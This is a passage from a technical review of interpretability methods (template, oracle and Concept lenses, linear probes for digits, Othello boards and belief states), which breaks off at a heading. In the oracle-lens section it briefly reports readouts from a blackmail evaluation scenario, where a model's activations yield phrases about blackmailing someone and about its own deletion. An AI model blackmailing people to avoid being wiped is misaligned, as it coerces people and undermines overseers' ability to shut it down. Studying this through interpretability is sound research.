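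Gurnee and colleagues then tested 126 multi-hop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, and counted how often each lens ranked the intermediate in its top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens but much worse as the intermediates grew longer, while the template lens performed roughly the same at every length. A test of 112 swaps, 59 of them on concepts of several tokens, showed the same pattern. The small differences between the lenses on single tokens reversed on an earlier set of 50 prompts, so neither was consistently better there. A pilot in *Template lens*, a public release for Qwen3.6-27B, reproduced the token-length pattern, but it covers only 12 words and so provides little evidence about performance among thousands of words.

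The template lens has a more serious weakness in early layers, where it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. This is probably because every passage used to make a template ends just before the model outputs the word. The template therefore picks up anything that tends to precede the word, including signs that the word will be the model's answer. On the black-hole prompt, the template for "event horizon" could match before the template for "black hole" does.

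Its final-layer readouts are also less reliable than those of the Jacobian lens. On transcripts where the model's next word was in the vocabulary, that word ranked in the top ten only 67 percent of the time. A small set of words ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and the researchers removed them from the list.

The lens is also limited to vocabulary entries that someone has prepared, and each entry takes a few hundred model runs. A larger public vocabulary, part of *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, has 13,731 entries for Qwen3.6-27B, including "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means".

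### The oracle lens

No one can list every phrase of four or more tokens in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues built the oracle lens, which generates its own candidates. They first trained a reconstructor, a model that predicts the template vector a phrase would have. They then froze the reconstructor and trained a second model, the oracle, to list phrases for a given activation. Gong and colleagues report that the pipeline creates the oracle's first training examples by breaking activations down into directions from a dictionary of phrases. Reinforcement learning then rewards the oracle when the vectors of its phrases add up to something close to the activation.

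Let $\tilde{x}$ be the centred and whitened activation, $p_1,\dots,p_K$ the phrases and $R$ the reconstructor. The lens chooses weights $a_k \ge 0$ to bring $\sum_k a_k R(p_k)$ as close as possible to $\tilde{x}$. The fraction of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{x} - \sum_k a_k R(p_k)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{x}\rVert^2} .$$

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the average was 31 percent. A few dominant directions cannot account for this score, because whitening gives all directions similar variance. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens might extract only content the model could put into words. A simpler explanation is that a few short phrases cannot capture most of an activation. A public version, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, uses a different model and reconstructor. It reached 15.5 percent on Qwen3.6-27B, up from 12.0 percent before reinforcement learning.

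Readouts of ten four-token phrases contain much more than a word list. In the blackmail scenario, they included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". For code that deletes dictionary entries while looping over the dictionary, they included "delete keys while iterating" and the error this would cause.

At most positions, the phrases were predictions of upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries they were often comments on the situation. For example, one email in the blackmail scenario said that the AI system would be wiped. At the email's timestamp, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", whereas text sampled from the model at the same point continued only with "2 hours ago". The reward was the same at every position, so the difference between positions presumably comes from the activations. The exact wording is less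 certain, because several phrases can have similar vectors and the oracle is a language model that favors some phrasings over others.

The oracle lens uses a frozen reconstructor to try to limit confabulation. In natural language autoencoders, the model that writes the description and the model that rebuilds the activation are trained together, so they could develop a code that misleads human readers. The oracle lens fixes the mapping from phrases to vectors before the oracle's reinforcement learning begins. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this makes confabulation rarer, but they report no direct comparison.

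### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues wanted to find directions for arbitrary phrases without training new models or preparing a large vocabulary. Their Concept Lens first proposes candidate phrases, then scores them.

To propose candidates, the method takes up to 60 tokens from the top 100 entries of the Jacobian lens or R-lens and treats each as the possible start of a phrase. The model under study receives the original prompt, a statement that a reader "will think a concept:", and one of these tokens, which it then extends into a phrase of at most four tokens. On the black-hole prompt, the model completed "black" to "black hole". The method scores at most 25 candidates per layer.

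To score a phrase $C$, the method places it in a carrier prompt. This tells the model to "Remember the following concept in your mind", gives the phrase, and continues with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Only the phrase differs between carrier prompts, so differences in the activations over the final sentence must come from it. The direction for the phrase is

$$v_C = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big),$$

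where $h_t(C)$ is the activation at position $t$ of the carrier prompt and $\mu_t$ is the average there over other concepts. The weights $\alpha_t$ favour positions that best reproduced the known directions of 300 single-token words. The model reads the tokens in order, so "black hole" and "hole black" can get different vectors.

If the carrier activations come from a different layer than the activation under study, the method finds a vector at the studied layer that has about the same effect through the averaged Jacobian. It then ranks phrases and ordinary tokens together by the cosine between each one's predicted effect on the final layer and the activation's predicted effect. The score does not depend on the probability with which the model proposed a phrase.

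Gong and colleagues tested whether this direction represents the whole phrase by taking 500 words that have their own token, splitting them into pieces, such as "air" and "port", and deriving a direction from the pieces. Among the 500 known directions, the closest was the original word's in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. Averaging the directions of the two pieces identified the original word in at most 66.8 percent. As in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, every test word exists as a single token, and the model may assemble such words more reliably than phrases like "black hole". A harder test used 37 pairs of phrases that start with the same token. On the three smaller models, Concept Lens matched both phrases to their prompts in 19 to 26 pairs, compared with 7 to 18 for averaged token directions.

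The main test used 2,400 multi-hop prompts with intermediates of two to four tokens. Gong and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the intermediate reached the top ten at any of 26 to 52 middle layers. In another version, they supplied the correct phrase as a candidate, so only the scoring could fail. The table gives success rates in percent for Concept Lens with each kind of token direction, and for a template lens they built with 38,400 entries.

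| Model | Jacobian | Jacobian, supplied | R-lens | R-lens, supplied | Template | Template, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 91.9 | 61.9 | 95.9 | 19.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 90.9 | 52.6 | 90.6 | 22.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 98.8 | 55.7 | 90.5 | 21.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 80.2 | 40.3 | 90.6 | 21.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 80.8 |

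A random ordering succeeded less than 0.4 percent of the time in either version. The large gap between the two versions comes mostly from the proposal step. With Jacobian directions, the model proposed the right phrase for only 30 to 56 percent of prompts. The template lens had a similar problem because its vocabulary contained only 25.7 percent of the intermediates. When an intermediate was in the vocabulary, it reached the top ten 77 to 91 percent of the time.

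The supplied-candidate columns do not compare the two scoring methods on equal terms. In Concept Lens, the correct phrase competed with at most 25 other phrases per layer plus the token vocabulary. In the template lens, it also competed with all 38,400 stored entries, some of which presumably had similar meanings.

It is unclear how much of Concept Lens's output comes from the activation, because the proposing model also reads the prompt. Without any first-token clue, the models still proposed the right phrase for 43 to 71 percent of prompts. On Qwen3.6-27B, the prompt alone worked better than the prompt with an R-lens clue. The evidence from the activation therefore has to come mainly from the scoring. Gong and colleagues compared their score with the phrase's probability as a continuation of the proposal prompt. They used R-lens directions and included only cases where the model had proposed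 the right phrase by itself. Their score put the phrase in the top ten more often than the probability did on all five models, by 28 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 14 on Gemma-3-12B, but only two to four on the others.

Another control shows that the score depends on the activation. The researchers kept the candidates and their directions fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired prompt about a different concept. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct phrases among the top ten candidates fell from 71.1 to 1.0 percent. This rules out the possibility that the score merely favours familiar phrases, but it does not prove that the original activation encoded "black hole". An activation that encoded only "gravity" and "trapped light" would also resemble "black hole" more than one from a prompt about an unrelated concept would.

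Results also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers rephrased 1,518 of the prompts in three ways, the success rate ranged from 43 to 56 percent on Gemma-3-12B but never exceeded 4.2 percent on Qwen3-14B. Qwen may not form the intermediate under those wordings, or the lens may miss it, and the readout alone is not enough to tell which.

### Swapping whole phrases

Concept swaps provide stronger evidence that the models use these representations. Gong and colleagues paired prompts that ask for the same property of two different concepts. In the first prompt, they removed the first concept's direction from the last 12 positions and added the second concept's direction at the last few. They set the strength of the addition from the second prompt rather than choosing it based on the results. A swap counted as clean if the second prompt's answer entered the top ten and the original answer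 left it.

With Jacobian directions, 15.7 percent of swaps were clean on Qwen3.6-27B and 59.0 percent on Llama-3.3-70B, with the other models in between. R-lens directions gave similar rates, and random directions of matched size gave at most 1.6 percent. Adding the new concept without removing the old one often produced the new answer, but the original answer stayed in the top ten more often. Removing the old concept alone rarely produced the new answer.

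Template directions gave clean swaps in only 1.4 to 9.8 percent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the Tchaikovsky result and the 112 swaps on Claude. The models, passages and editing rules all differ, and whitening may also contribute, because the best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best for inserting it. In the invented example, activations before "black hole" shift by $(10, 2)$, but the template points along $(0.1, 2)$, so adding it would barely change the first coordinate.

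### Comparison with the oracle lens, and costs

Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with a public oracle lens on the same 2,400 prompts, using the only layer of Qwen3.6-27B that the oracle can read. Each method could return ten phrases. The correct concept appeared in 2.2 percent of the oracle's outputs, 1.1 percent of Concept Lens outputs with Jacobian directions, and 2.8 percent with R-lens directions. These rates are too low to favour either method. The tested layer comes just before roughly layers 50 to 60, where first tokens become readable in that model.

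The compute requirements differ far more clearly. These figures from Gong and colleagues are for Qwen3.6-27B, in hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, and exclude the compute needed to fit the Jacobian lens itself.

| Method | Layers | GPU-hours to prepare | API fees | Storage | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | none | 5 GiB | 4.4 s |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30 | $1,500–2,000 | 43 GiB | 0.56 s |
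| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) | none | 169 GiB | 5.1 s |

Concept Lens suits a researcher who wants to inspect a few hundred prompts on a new model. The template lens takes longer to prepare but then processes each prompt about eight times faster. On a single GPU, the time saved makes up for the extra preparation after roughly 19,000 to 28,000 prompts, leaving aside the fees.

### Concepts without relations

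Gurnee and colleagues point out that their lens treats an activation as a flat collection of concepts, while the model may combine concepts into relations or assign them roles. Longer phrases recover some of this structure. "Blackmail him by revealing" specifies an act, a target and a means, which "black" and "ext" do not. But a list of ten phrases does not show how the phrases relate to each other, or what attitude the model takes to any of them. When the researchers told models not to think about a concept, the concept appeared in the readout about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it.

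## Linear probes for numbers, states and other content without a name

Every lens describes a model's representations with words or phrases, but much of what a model represents has no such name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that most of a model's representational features can't be built from a handful of Jacobian-lens directions. A linear probe doesn't need a name for the content because the researcher supplies labelled examples instead. The label can be a digit, the contents of a square on a game board, or a list of probabilities.

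### Training and testing a probe

The researcher runs the model on inputs with known labels $y_i$ and, for each input, saves the activation $h_i$ at one layer and one position. Some probes pool several positions instead. The researcher usually trains the probe on most of the $(h_i, y_i)$ pairs and tests it on the rest.

If the label is one of $K$ classes, the probe gives each class a probability,

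$$\hat{p}(k \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_k ,$$

and training chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{p}(y_i \mid h_i) .$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction in activation space for one class. The usual test score is the share of unseen examples for which the correct class gets the highest probability.

If the label is a number or a list of numbers, training minimises the squared error instead:

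$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - W h_i - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

With $\lambda$ above zero this is ridge regression, which discourages large weights. The test score is usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average label.

A probe's score on its training examples means little. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and a linear regression with that many inputs and 1,800 examples can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The test score can also mislead if the same number occurs in both the training and test data. For example, the probe can give the correct digit for 47 by memorising that 47's activation goes with the digit 7.

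### Digits on a circle

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first looked at the mistakes models make in addition. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. A model working with rough magnitudes would more often be off by one or two. Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit.

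For a digit $t$ in base $b$, the target is a point on a circle,

$$\mathrm{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right].$$

The probe is a matrix $P$ with two rows, and training minimises $\sum \lVert Ph - \mathrm{circle}_b(t)\rVert^2$. Multiplying the angle of the point $Ph$ by $b/2\pi$ gives the decoded digit.

In base 10, each digit takes up 36 degrees, so the units digit of 47 is at $7 \times 36 = 252$ degrees, which is the point $(-0.31, -0.95)$. If the probe returns $(-0.25, -0.90)$, the angle is about 254.5 degrees, and dividing by 36 gives 7.07, which rounds to 7. The probe for the tens digit should return a point near 144 degrees, which gives 4. The circle places 9 next to 0, whereas a regression directly onto the values 0 to 9 would place them furthest apart. The probe still maps the activation to a point linearly, and only the conversion from point to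 angle is nonlinear.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and took the activation at the last token of each. They trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the numbers on Llama and 92 percent on Mistral. At Mistral's best layer, they made no mistakes. Mistral has one token per digit, but Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input does not show that the middle digit of 375 is 7.

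The same procedure did much worse in every other base, usually recovering at most 20 percent of the numbers. The number of digits cannot explain why base 10 did better than bases 9 and 11, because numbers up to 2,000 need up to four digits in all three. Treating the whole number as one digit in base 2,000 worked less than 1 percent of the time. That test is very hard because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the poor result does not rule out that the model represents approximate size. Levy and Geva found ordinary linear probes less effective than circular ones. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports poor results from linear probes on three-digit arithmetic, while other probes recovered the model's output accurately in deeper layers.

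To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation's component in the plane of one digit. This moves the digit halfway round its circle, so reversing the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. An edit based on a linear probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The circles clearly affect the output, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number.

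### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the regression in the opposite direction and predicted the activation from the number. For a number $a$ they fitted

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right],$$

where $C$ is the fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The term $a$ moves along a line while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

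This format would make addition easy, because adding numbers amounts to adding angles. For 47 + 25, the two numbers are at 252 and 180 degrees on the circle with period 10. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 degrees after a full turn, which represents the digit 2. On the circle with period 100, they are at 169.2 and 90 degrees, and their sum of 259.2 degrees represents the number 72.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They suspect that the MLPs add the angles using identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but could not isolate that step.

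They tested the fit by replacing the activation for one number with the fitted helix for another and measuring how much the score of the new correct answer rose. On GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the true activation, 6.1 for the nine directions in which activations vary most, and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, however, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so the activation probably contains other information about numbers that these tasks use.

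Months and weekdays also have their own circles, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B mostly answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle of twelve. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from such a question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model wrote the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never wrote a month.

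They trained their probes only on addition. For each period $T$ from 1 to 150, one linear map predicted $\sin(2\pi(a+b)/T)$ and another predicted the cosine. The probes could recover the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these probes to change the sum inside questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, changing the sum in "What is four months after March?" from 7 to 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. In all three tasks, the output shifted towards the answer for the new sum. The edits had to be ten times the natural size, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else.

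Probes for the circle of twelve worked throughout the model at the word for the month. At the final position, they did not work reliably until layers 22 to 25, although the answer began to form at layer 18. The circle can therefore be decoded from the activations, but apparently not where the model does the addition. Feucht and colleagues searched only the five directions of greatest variance, so they could have missed a fainter circle at layer 18.

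A periodic pattern also does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same text and examined their input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. A Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every network. They trained linear probes to predict the units digit and scored them from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The probe scored 85 on the transformer's vectors but stayed at chance on those of the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10.

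They prove with a simple construction that this can happen. The construction represents a number $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the units digit, by the single value $Ar + Bm$. The peak at period 10 depends on $A$ but not on $B$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.01$, 47 lies at 7.04 and 57 at 7.05, so numbers with the same units digit cluster together. With $A = B = 1$, the numbers 38, 47 and 56 all lie at 11, and no probe can tell their units digits apart. Whether a probe can separate the digits depends on how far apart the digit groups lie compared with the spread within each group.

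### The board in Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any opposing discs it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares such as "A4", without the board or the rules, yet just 0.01 percent of its predicted moves were illegal.

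To find out whether a network trained on Othello moves tracked the board, Li et al. trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent, not much better than the roughly 27 percent they reached on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reached 1.7 percent on the trained network but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained one. Li et al. concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

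Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and trained linear probes on 3.5 million games. The table shows the percentage of squares that each method classified correctly in their tests.

| Method | Labels | Earliest layer tested | Best layer |
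|---|---|---|---|
| Most common contents of the square at that move | colours | 61.8 | – |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The choice of labels determined whether a linear probe could read the board. Let $m$ be $+1$ for my disc and $-1$ for yours, and let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour of the disc is then the product $ms$, with $+1$ for black. A linear probe can read $m$ and $s$ separately but cannot multiply them. A non-linear probe can, so its high score reflects a multiplication that the probe did itself. The linear colour probe failed because of its labels, so its failure is not evidence that the board was missing. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies with the new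 labels.

The network uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to change the owner of a disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use a shortcut for late positions, although editing its board representation still worked there.

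Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy using a method that needs no labels, so the earlier result is less likely to depend on one small network or on a trained probe.

### Probability distributions

A board has one correct state, but a model that reads ambiguous text should keep several possibilities open. One simple source of such text is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. It has three hidden states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, which determine what comes next. If $\eta$ lists an observer's current probabilities for the states, seeing the symbol $x$ changes them to

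$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} .$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. After "0, 1", only $S_R$ is possible. After "1, 0", $S_0$ and $S_1$ each have a probability of one half. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ and lead to different predictions for later symbols.

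Shai and colleagues recovered such beliefs by linear regression in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. For the process in their main experiment, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal does not come from the fitting procedure.

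The result was more informative for a process with 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with only 0.31. The regression needed the activations of all layers together, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states.

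Real text depends on many hidden variables. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examined processes with several independent hidden variables and found that the beliefs about each variable occupy their own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. This makes probing easier, because a probe can read one variable with little interference from the rest.

Jerpelea found a confound in the test that used more ordinary text, where a planted variable moved between neighbouring states on a ring. The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring. But just after a move from state 2 to state 3, the activation may still reflect state 2, which alone would pull the averages of neighbouring states together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first move, the ring vanished from the two directions of greatest variance. A fainter ring remained in another plane, which explained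 38 percent of the variation among the averages, and the true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the same stretch of text, the student trained on random jumps tracked the current state as well as the main student did, as expected if the main student's advantage comes from knowing the ring.

Large pretrained models also form estimates of this kind. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. They trained a probe to tell nine possible means apart, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Its accuracy rose from 87 percent at the earliest layer to 99 percent at the last. The high early accuracy calls for caution, because a single attention layer can already average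 the numbers in the prompt. The probe alone does not show that the model uses that average to predict the next number.

The means lie along a curve, which limits both probing and editing with a single direction. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs, but its accuracy fell on pairs further away. When the researchers pushed activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions had far too wide a spread as they passed through 500. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the original.

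### A running count of characters

Token readouts from Sonnet 4.5 did not show the length of the line the model was writing. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, had studied line breaking in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it counts characters by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The activations for successive totals lie along a curve in a few dimensions. Different features are active for different stretches of the line, much as place cells in an animal's brain fire at different locations.

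To decide whether to break a line, the model must compare the length of the next word with the space that remains. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that twist the count curve to estimate the distance to the edge. The model then places its estimates of the two lengths at right angles to each other, so that a straight boundary separates the cases that need a break from those that do not. They confirmed this account with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

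*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the set-up on public models. It wraps 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and labels each token with the number of characters since the last line break. Individual features again responded to particular stretches of the line, but automatically written descriptions of these features often left out their role in counting. Describing activations in words can therefore miss content that numerical labels reveal.

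*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks the count as a small network trains. The curve appeared around the time the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the directions that hold the count did no harm early in training, but it did increasing harm as the curve formed.

### What the probe learns by itself

The colour probe on the Othello network shows how a probe can supply part of the answer itself. Even a linear probe can do this if its inputs are repetitive. For example, a part-of-speech probe can learn to label activations for "dog" as "noun", which requires the activations to identify the word but not to represent nouns as a group.

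Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a second set of labels. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task} .$$

If two hypothetical probes both score 97 percent on parts of speech, but one scores 70 percent on the control task and the other 92, their selectivities are 27 and 5 points. The more selective probe's result is better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that several popular probes were not selective on ELMo, an early language model.

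A control task of this kind would add little to the digit experiment, because the 200 test numbers never occur in training and no probe could learn their random labels. The comparison with other bases serves as a similar control in that experiment, as do the shuffled beliefs and the randomly ordered helix in the other studies.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender who must transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block. The total cost in bits is

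$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{\text{block } i+1} \mid h_{\text{block } i+1}\big),$$

where $n_1$ is the size of the first block, $K$ the number of classes, $S$ the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A good prediction makes the next block cheap to send.

Encoding 2,000 units digits without a probe takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per digit, or about 6,640 bits in all. If a probe is at chance for the first 100 examples and then gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, each remaining digit takes 0.15 bits and the total is about 620. A probe that stays at chance for 1,000 examples before reaching the same level would need about 3,470 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the digit is much easier to extract from the activations that gave the shorter code.

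Testing a probe on a new kind of input helps show what it detects. Levy and Geva's digit probes, applied without retraining to the words "zero" to "fifty", identified the number 68.6 percent of the time at Llama's best layer. A probe that relied on the appearance of numerals could not do this. The success of addition probes on months is stronger evidence, because those probes also changed the model's answers. However, a probe can fail on new inputs even when the model represents the content. Sarfati and colleagues' probes failed on distant means because the model's representation of them is curved.

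### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, test this by deleting it. They train a linear probe, remove its directions from the activation with a projection,

$$h' = (I - P)\,h ,$$

and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe can find the property, then let the model continue with the reduced activation. If its output gets worse by more than it does after the removal of equally many random directions, the model was probably using something in the deleted part. They found that a property's probing accuracy did not predict how much its removal hurt the model.

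Deletion can overstate a property's importance if the deleted directions also carry other information the model needs, and understate it if the model has a second, non-linear copy of the property. The first problem is severe in arithmetic, where most quantities depend on the same few digits. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, the final 1 follows from $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a probe for the last digit of the answer may just be detecting the product 21.

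Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tried to separate these possibilities for addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They asked whether a quantity is decodable, what shape its values form, whether that shape belongs to the quantity or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it. To test which quantity the shape belongs to, they deleted the directions of all related quantities on a list drawn up in advance. They counted the shape as the quantity's own if the evidence for it got stronger, and as inherited otherwise.

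In unaltered activations, 89 percent of the combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed the decodability test. This test checks only whether the average activations for different values differ by more than chance, so it is easier to pass than a held-out accuracy test. Ownership was judged for 1,330 combinations, some of which repeat the same quantity with rescaled or otherwise altered activations, and 81 percent of them had inherited shapes. Deleting a probe's directions at the final "=" lowered the model's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and deleting only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points. Only 46 combinations passed all four tests.

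The low total partly reflects strict thresholds and the choice of related quantities. The last digit of a product was almost certain to be classed as inherited, because it is a function of the partial product, and deleting the partial product's directions will normally remove the digit's as well. It was classed as inherited in all 30 of its combinations, yet in two of the three models, deleting the digit's shape still lowered the correct answer's score by more than the threshold. Across all quantities, the output depended on owned and inherited shapes about equally often, in 41 and 42 percent of cases. A deletion can therefore show that a set of directions affects the output without showing that the model uses them for the labeled quantity.

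## Reading content spread over several token positions

Most probes in the studies above read one activation at a time, which works only if the model collects the relevant information in a single activation. Suppose a model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), and a researcher can read its activations at several consecutive token positions between the question and the answer.

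The model may copy 74 to many of these positions. Reading any one of them is then enough, and reading several only reduces noise. It may instead keep 74 at one position and 6 at another, so a probe at either position finds only half of the content. A single value may also be split across positions. If one position held the tens digit of 80 and another held the units digit, a probe would need both activations to recover 80.

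This last case is hard to recognise because 74 and 6 determine 80 whether or not the model has added them. A method that combines positions can therefore output a result that the model never computed.

### Ways to combine positions

Let $h_1,\dots,h_T$ be the activations at $T$ positions in one layer. The table lists the common ways to combine them into one vector $z$ or one score $s$, a step called pooling.

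| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Last token | $z = h_T$ |
| Mean | $z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$ |
| Maximum of each coordinate | $z_i = \max_t h_{t,i}$ |
| Maximum score | $s = \max_t w^\top h_t$ |
| Attention-weighted | $z = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, with $\alpha_t = e^{q^\top h_t} / \sum_j e^{q^\top h_j}$ |
| Concatenation | $z = [h_1; h_2; \dots; h_T]$ |

Reading only the last token is enough if the model has carried the content forward to it. Averaging gives every position the same weight and ignores the order of the positions. In attention-weighted pooling, the vector $q$ that determines each position's weight is trained along with the probe.

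Concatenation loses nothing. A linear probe on the concatenated vector has separate weights for each position,

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_t W_t h_t ,$$

and mean pooling is the special case where all the $W_t$ are equal. The price is size. An activation in DeepSeek V3, a large open model, has 7,168 coordinates, so 50 positions give the probe 358,400 inputs and make it even easier to fit arbitrary labels. The positions also have to correspond from one example to the next, which rarely happens in ordinary text.

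### Which rule works when

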